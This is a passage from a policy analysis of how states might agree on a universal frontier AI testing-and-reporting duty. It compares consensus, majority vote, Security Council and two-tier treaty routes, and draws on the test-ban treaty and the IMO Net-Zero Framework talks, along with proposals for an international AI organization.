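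### India and the Gulf states

India mainly uses models today but wants to build them. Its government subsidizes computing power for local firms that train their own, and its guidelines of November 2025 rely mostly on existing laws instead of a new one for AI. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, which imposed no obligations. It would probably accept a testing duty that began well above the level of Indian models, but it might not accept a threshold that its companies expected to reach within a few years. India also has a long record of objecting to rules written by others, including Resolution 1540 and the WTO investment agreement, so its consent would depend on how the rules were made as well as what they required.

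The Gulf states' position is harder to determine. The head of the United Arab Emirates' telecommunications regulator co-chaired a UN-organized meeting on AI governance in July 2025. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) presents the meeting's theme as "inclusive, trusted, and innovative" governance, but it summarizes other people's discussions, so it is poor evidence of what the Emirates would accept.

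Their investments are better evidence. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building very large data centers with American partners, and a pause would reduce the return on them. Both countries also depend on American export licenses for chips. In November 2025 the United States allowed one company in each country to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Before voting for a rule Washington opposed, a Gulf government would have to consider how the vote might affect its next license, so it might vote based more on American policy than on its own costs.

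### What user states want in return

The formula suggests that user states should be happy with strict rules for other countries' companies, and some of their statements fit this. Brazil's president called for AI regulation at the UN General Assembly in September. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, Costa Rica proposed comparable risk classifications, shared incident reporting and steps toward mutual recognition of tests, according to a UN transcript.

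Most developing countries put development first. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for more than 130 of them, told the same meeting that AI was "first and foremost, a development issue". The Group of 77 (2026) asked for finance, technology transfer, computing capacity and "policy space". It endorsed safe and trustworthy AI and human oversight, but said concrete support must accompany these principles. Its statement did not mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a research body that developing countries run jointly, asked for benefit-sharing and objected to a handful of large economies making decisions alone.

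A user state may therefore withhold its consent to a rule it likes in order to get something it likes more. In the example, the developer gains 2 from its favorite rule and each user gains 1.8. If a hundred users each demanded a payment of 0.05, the developer would refuse, because it would have to pay 5 for a rule worth 2 to it. Every state would be worse off than with the rule, although each user had asked for less than 3 percent of its gain. Adding users leaves the ceiling unchanged only if they judge the rule by its own costs and benefits.

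Bargaining could also make a stricter rule possible. If the example has one challenger and four users, then when the rule rises from 1.5 to 2, the challenger loses 2 and each user gains another 0.65, or 2.6 in total. The users could compensate the challenger and still gain. Real governments would find this hard because some of the world's poorest states would be paying China or the Gulf states, whereas under the Montreal Protocol rich countries paid poor ones to join. The poorest states would have to offer something other than cash, such as access to their markets.

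Access to models is a more likely inducement. At their June summit, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). A supplier could make access conditional on accepting safety rules, but the United States could equally use it to keep partners away from rules it dislikes. In June, a State Department official offered partners "innovation sovereignty" as the alternative to global governance, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

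Safety and access may also conflict within a single declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with a commitment to advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". A threshold that kept dangerous models off the market would serve the first two aims but limit availability.

### Objections on grounds of sovereignty

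A state with no frontier developer may still dislike an outside body having authority over AI. The Group of 77 asked for full respect for national sovereignty. At the July dialogue, China's ambassador in Geneva tied capacity-building to digital sovereignty, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Later that month, China submitted a position paper to the UN calling for equal AI sovereignty, according to Tao and Sun's *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026).

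In the formula this is again a fixed cost. Suppose it is 3 for the user state to accept any outside authority. The state then gains only if 2*s* − 0.2*s*² is greater than 3, which is true when *s* is between about 1.84 and 8.16. It rejects mild rules because they are not worth the intrusion, but accepts fairly strict ones. The challenger still refuses anything above 1.5, so no rule is acceptable to all three states. Softening the text to win over the sovereignty-minded user state would make the problem worse. Reducing the intrusion would help more, for example by limiting inspection to countries that have frontier developers.

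A government can also cite sovereignty when its real objection is the cost, or when it wants a better offer. One way to tell is to offer an exemption from inspection. A state that worries about outside authority should become more willing to agree, while one that wants money or technology will probably raise another objection.

### States that become developers

The cost map's most serious weakness is that it may soon be out of date. The cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. The AI Index notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than xAI's Grok 4, performs comparably on several benchmarks. Many governments also want to do more than use models. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the July dialogue, and that the chairs'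 summary stressed building the capacity to develop AI as well as having access to it.

If the user state in the example starts developing its own frontier models and its cost rises from 0.2 to 2, its limit falls from 10 to 1. It becomes the group's least willing member, below both the developer and the original challenger, because it has a developer's costs but still gains less from the rule. A government that expects to build such models may take that position years before it has any.

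However, cheaper models do not necessarily lead to more frontier developers, because the best models also keep improving. The AI Index estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. A country that matches last year's best model on a modest budget may be no closer to matching this year's.

The number of states with a reason to object will therefore depend on how the rule defines its threshold. If it covers only the most capable models at any given time, a few states will continue to bear nearly all the cost. If it sets a fixed level of dangerous ability, such as real help in making a biological weapon, more countries will have developers above the threshold every year. The fixed level makes more sense for safety, because a model that can help build a weapon is no less dangerous when better models exist. But a fixed level would turn user states into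 states that pay, and under a consensus rule each of them could then block any tightening of the threshold.

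## Choosing a decision rule for a universal frontier AI standard

Suppose a government wants every state to commit to requiring developers to test their most capable models for severe risks before release and report the results. This would burden the states that host those developers far less than a capability threshold or a pause would. If states cannot adopt this commitment under a given decision rule, they are unlikely to adopt anything stricter under it.

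The duty to test and report could stay the same for decades, but the details would soon be out of date. As models improve, someone has to keep deciding which ones count as the most capable, which dangers developers must look for and which tests are good enough. The table compares five ways of adopting the commitment and revising those details.

| Route | Who can block | Default outcome | How the tests change | How failure would show |
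|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of all states | Any state | No rule at first, then the old tests | By consensus again | No text, or a duty to test "where appropriate" |
| Majority vote of all states | A large enough minority; in practice, host states that stay out | No text; after adoption, no duty for states that do not ratify | By whatever procedure the treaty sets | A big majority without the states that matter |
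| Small standard-setting body | Any member, if it works by consensus | The existing standard | By decision of the members alone | Laws that exist only on paper, or a host state that ignores the body |
| Security Council resolution | Any permanent member, or any seven members | No resolution; after adoption, the text stands until it expires or the Council replaces it | By new resolution | A veto, or a binding duty with undefined terms |
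| Core text for all, stricter duties for host states | Depends on who votes on each part; host states can refuse the stricter duties | The core may stand alone | By a separate procedure for each part | Near-universal membership with no host states in the stricter part |

Consensus among all states would probably produce a text, since the General Assembly's 2024 resolution already encourages testing before release. A binding text is much less likely. The United States rejects global governance of AI, and any other member could hold out for money, technology or something unrelated. If a binding text were adopted, each state could block changes to the list of tests. Consensus works best for a general principle that will not need revising.

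The Security Council could act faster and bind every state. Both leading developer states have a veto there, so the states that can block a decision are roughly the ones whose participation is indispensable. A veto would at least be public, but the Council is more likely to disappoint by ordering states to carry out "appropriate" tests without defining the word, which is still undefined under Resolution 1540 after 22 years. The Council can replace a text within days if the five permanent members agree, but it may not return to technical details once political attention has faded.

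### Treaties adopted by vote after a deadlock

Supporters of a blocked treaty have several times got it adopted by taking it to a body that decides by vote. In 1996 India blocked a draft ban on all nuclear test explosions in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three, with five abstentions.

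The vote got the text adopted, but the treaty comes into force only when 44 named states with nuclear reactors have ratified it. India was one of the 44, and objected to that clause as well as to the lack of a timetable for disarmament. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. The states yet to ratify include the United States and China, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The effort did produce a monitoring network, which detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017.

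The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after three states had blocked it. Ratification by any 50 states was enough to bring the treaty into force, which happened in December 2014. But Russia never signed it, and the United States, the largest arms exporter, signed without ratifying and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to join.

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons went furthest in this direction. A UN conference adopted it by 122 votes to one, with one abstention, and no nuclear-armed state took part. It came into force in 2021, after reaching the required 50 ratifications. So far it binds only states that had no nuclear weapons, though its supporters hope it will stigmatize the weapons over time.

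Adopting a standard by vote removes formal vetoes, but it leaves pivotal states as powerful as before because they can still refuse to ratify. If the treaty's entry-into-force clause names those states, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's does, any one of them can keep the treaty from taking effect. Otherwise, the treaty can take effect without changing their conduct. For example, an AI testing treaty ratified by 100 states without frontier developers would be in force but cover almost no frontier models.

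### The shipping vote of 2025 and its aftermath

A more recent case is the Net-Zero Framework proposed at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The framework would require large ships to use progressively cleaner fuel and pay for emissions above set limits. No single state can veto it. According to the IMO, committees decide by simple majority if consensus fails, while amendments to its pollution convention, MARPOL, need the support of two-thirds of the parties voting.

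In April 2025, 63 states supported the IMO's Net-Zero Framework, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). The United States was absent, and many other governments abstained. The United States campaigned against the framework over the summer, and when members met in October to adopt it, Saudi Arabia called for a one-year adjournment. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed*.

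The framework was easier to delay than to adopt. Postponement needed a simple majority, or 54 of the 106 votes cast. Adoption needed two-thirds, so even if all 63 of April's supporters had voted yes, 32 votes against would have defeated it. Only the 108 parties to the relevant part of MARPOL could vote on adoption, but 127 states voted or abstained on the delay. At least 19 states therefore took part in the vote to postpone a rule whose adoption they had no right to vote on. Anyone planning to win a vote on AI testing should check the threshold for adjournment as well as the threshold for adoption.

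Before the adjournment, members had also argued about how the framework should take effect once adopted. MARPOL amendments normally take effect by tacit acceptance, in which governments accept them by not objecting. Some states wanted explicit acceptance, which would have required enough governments to approve the framework individually. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, calls this dispute crucial to understanding the meeting. Explicit acceptance would have made the date of entry into force uncertain and probably much later, "if it happened at all". Opponents who lacked the votes to defeat the framework could thus have let it pass and then prevented it from taking effect.

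IMO (2025) announced that members would use the extra year to work "towards consensus", although their rules did not require consensus. In spring 2026 the members set up a working group and invited new amendments, according to IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026). By late November most of the states that spoke still backed the framework's main design, a University College London group reported in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for the lack of progress.

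The session to adopt the framework never resumed. Instead, members ended their talks on 4 December with a three-page outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) identifies several ways the outline is weaker than the framework. The framework had two levels of emissions targets, with higher charges for ships that missed both. The outline has a single set that would split in two at an unspecified date. It would also let companies invest in cleaner shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a common fund that helps developing countries. The rules would take effect in 2029 instead of 2027, and ships would first have to comply in 2030.

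This looks like dilution under majority rule, although members have not yet adopted the weaker version. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, told them that the outline was "not agreed text", according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Members will resume talks in April 2027 and could adopt a measure that autumn.

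The supporters had several possible reasons not to force a vote. Dominguez argued that a decision at the expense of unity would make it harder to write guidelines and set up verification later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, Xinhua). The supporters may also have been short of a two-thirds majority. Even a successful vote might not have been final, because parties that together register half the world's merchant tonnage can stop a MARPOL amendment by objecting within ten months. Large flag states had joined the opposition, according to The Maritime Executive, which also cites a *Financial Times* report that an American official threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the framework.

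The United States registers few of the world's merchant ships, so its influence came mainly from its power over trade. It could put similar pressure on supporters of an AI testing treaty through its control of chip exports. But the voting rule did make some difference, because the framework would have failed in April 2025 under a consensus requirement. Instead, its supporters can still bring it, or something close to it, to a vote.

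### AI proposals built around the indispensable states

Several proposals for AI institutions are designed to give the indispensable states enough control to make them join. An early example, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. National regulators would license and inspect developers, which would reduce the risk of foreign inspectors learning trade secrets. The organization would check whether each country's regulation met a common minimum.

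Certified countries would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. In the stronger version, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Penalties would then apply automatically unless governments organized to avoid them, much as an adverse FATF finding stands by default.

Trager and colleagues list weighted votes, permanent board seats and consensus as ways to give some states more influence, but they do not settle on a voting rule. They include consensus because they think it favors powerful states in practice. They also doubt that the organization should belong to the UN, because the interests of the Security Council's five permanent members diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear power.

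The plan's weak point is its penalty, an import ban, which mainly hurts countries that need foreign customers more than those customers need their products. If the United States stayed uncertified, other countries would have to give up most of the best models or ignore their own rule. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key state left, it could set off a cascade that weakened or ended the stronger version. No summit has created the organization.

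The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, has made a stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban large training runs everywhere. Every state could join, but at first only the United States and China would sit on its Executive Council. They would decide by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. Other states might be invited to debate but could not vote.

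The draft gives a veto only to the two states it treats as essential, the United States and China. If they cannot agree on a change to the rules, the old rules stand. But a medium-sized training run needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so if the inspectors disagree about a run, it does not go ahead.

For a duty to test and report, requiring both governments to approve every release would probably go too far, because each could hold up the other's products for commercial reasons. Instead, a council member could have the right to demand an additional test, and the developer could release the model once it had reported the result. This would be somewhat less safe than requiring approval, but both governments might accept it.

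*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a similar view of the large states when it considers who should approve updates to rules that AI chips would enforce themselves. If an update needs 70 of 100 votes, a state with 31 votes can block it, but a state with 20 cannot stop the others from passing a rule that slows down the chips or models it mainly uses. The paper therefore expects major states to insist on a veto. It adds that some people may want a supermajority to be able to overrule a powerful state, as a safeguard against concentrated power.

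Another approach is to develop shared practices before creating a formal agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes stages that start with evaluations of frontier models, then build on the network of national AI safety institutes and use the AI summits to develop safeguards. This suits a testing duty well, because institutes can compare and improve tests without a treaty. But as soon as a government wants those tests to be compulsory, countries again face the question of which voting rule to use.

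### Whether a small body can speak for the rest

The main objection to a small body is that AI affects every country, while only a few would write the rules. Trager and colleagues expect states with less advanced AI industries to be wary of exclusion. They cite ICANN, the private organization that manages internet domain names. It does parts of its job effectively, but governments that want more influence over it often say it lacks legitimate oversight. States that feel excluded may also comply poorly or join a rival body, such as China's new AI cooperation organization.

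If a testing duty fell mainly on a few host states and those states had votes, that would answer a complaint about burdens but not one about danger. People in Kenya or Peru could suffer from a pathogen designed with an American or Chinese model, however few duties their governments had. Their claim to a hearing rests on that risk rather than on being bound by the rule.

The excluded states would then be likely to complain that the tests were too lenient, because they would have reason to fear that the host states were protecting their own companies. Giving the excluded states seats could therefore make the standard stricter, although some might trade their votes for finance or access to models.

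Another reply is to give outsiders influence on the board without individual vetoes. Trager and colleagues want the board to include states with and without frontier developers, as well as technical experts and civil society. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves board seats for technologically advanced states, and to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. The Council's assembly has environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, which makes it harder for industry to dominate.

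They also suggest starting with a small group and expanding later. A working group might even make broad agreement easier, because reluctant states would know that the others could go ahead without them. But promised expansion is easy to postpone, and FATF is still a small club. A new body would do better to write the terms of admission and a share of seats for other states into its founding text.

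### A common core with stricter duties for host states

Under the last of the five routes, all states would accept a short core text, and states that host frontier developers would accept further obligations. The core might require every state to forbid the release of untested frontier models from its territory and to pass on reports of serious incidents. Host states would also have to maintain a competent regulator, give outside evaluators access, and share test results with other governments.

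The stricter duties should apply automatically to any state where a developer trains a sufficiently capable model. A list of named countries would go out of date and, as happened with the test-ban treaty, could give a state on the list an extra reason to object. An automatic trigger would also discourage developers from moving abroad to escape the rule, provided the new host had joined.

This arrangement still needs the host states. The treaty could require acceptance by states with at least half of the world's AI computing power before it took effect, much as shipping rules use tonnage. But the United States has so much of that computing power that this condition would probably give it a veto. Without the condition, the core could take effect while the stricter part had no important members.

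The host states can reduce this problem by first agreeing on the stricter duties among themselves. A universal body can then adopt the core by majority vote without putting those duties up for bargaining. Of the five routes, this combination looks the most promising for a testing duty, because it requires consent where consent is essential and prevents states with few duties from blocking the details.

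This plan would fail at the first step if the United States refused to join, as its present policy suggests it would. The other governments could then adopt the core standard without it and require test reports for models sold in their markets, building on the testing duties in the EU's AI Act. Companies might comply to keep their customers, even if their own government never joined. The requirement would not cover models that developers use only internally, and governments with small markets would have little power to enforce it.

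### Keeping the tests up to date

Treaty drafters have several ways to avoid a full renegotiation each time a technical detail changes.

| Device | Example | Time needed | Who can stop a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical annex with a simpler procedure | Chemical weapons lists | 90 days for objections | One objection sends it to a vote, which needs two-thirds |
| Tacit acceptance | MARPOL | At least 16 months after adoption | A third of parties, or parties with half of world tonnage |
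| Temporary emergency change | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Immediate, for 30 days | Either council member, when the 30 days end |
| Scheduled review | Net-Zero Framework | Every five years | Depends on the voting rule |

AI can advance faster than most of these. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When its most difficult tier launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and Epoch had declared the tier saturated. If a treaty body had adopted the test on its launch day under MARPOL's procedure, the test would have been too easy by the time it became compulsory.

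A safety test built on difficult scientific tasks could become outdated as quickly as FrontierMath, although FrontierMath does not measure danger. A five-year review would be far too slow for updating such tests, but it could still be useful for broader questions, such as whether host states should take on further duties.

It is hard to keep the definition of a covered model current. A regulator has to decide which models to test before it has any test results, and the amount of computation used in training is easy to measure. In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested requiring a license above about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and said that the figure would need adjusting. By mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above that level.

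A treaty body would have to raise the compute threshold to keep the rule aimed at the few most capable models. But better training methods also make models trained with the same amount of computation more capable each year, so the body might have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same level of danger. No automatic formula can settle which of these goals the members want, so the treaty should state the threshold's purpose before it delegates the number to experts.

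Once the purpose is settled, a technical committee could revise the threshold and the tests, and its changes could take effect unless enough states objected. The number of objections needed matters as much as the deadline. In a treaty with 193 parties, a one-third rule would require 65 objectors, which no small group of developer states could muster. If states with half the world's computing power could also block a change, the United States could probably do so alone. It might require that power as a condition of joining, but sponsors should know that they are granting it.

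The drafters must also choose what happens to an urgent change if members disagree. In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a computing threshold immediately when waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it, so either can restore the old threshold by doing nothing. Under the opposite default, a new safety test would stay in place until members voted to remove it. That would protect the standard better against a single holdout, but developers could be left running obsolete tests, and governments might refuse to join.

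A default that favors strictness would be easier to accept if governments agreed in advance on when to relax the rules. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on the risks and the most promising ways to address them. It predicts that many answers would contradict each other now, but that views will converge as the risks become clearer. It also encourages companies to turn the minimum conditions they now set for releasing a model into conditions that would be sufficient to ease an international limit.

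For a testing duty, the equivalent would be a published standard for when to retire a test, such as when every leading model passes it or a better test covers the same danger. The committee could then drop tests that meet that standard on its own authority, while any other reduction in testing would need a vote.
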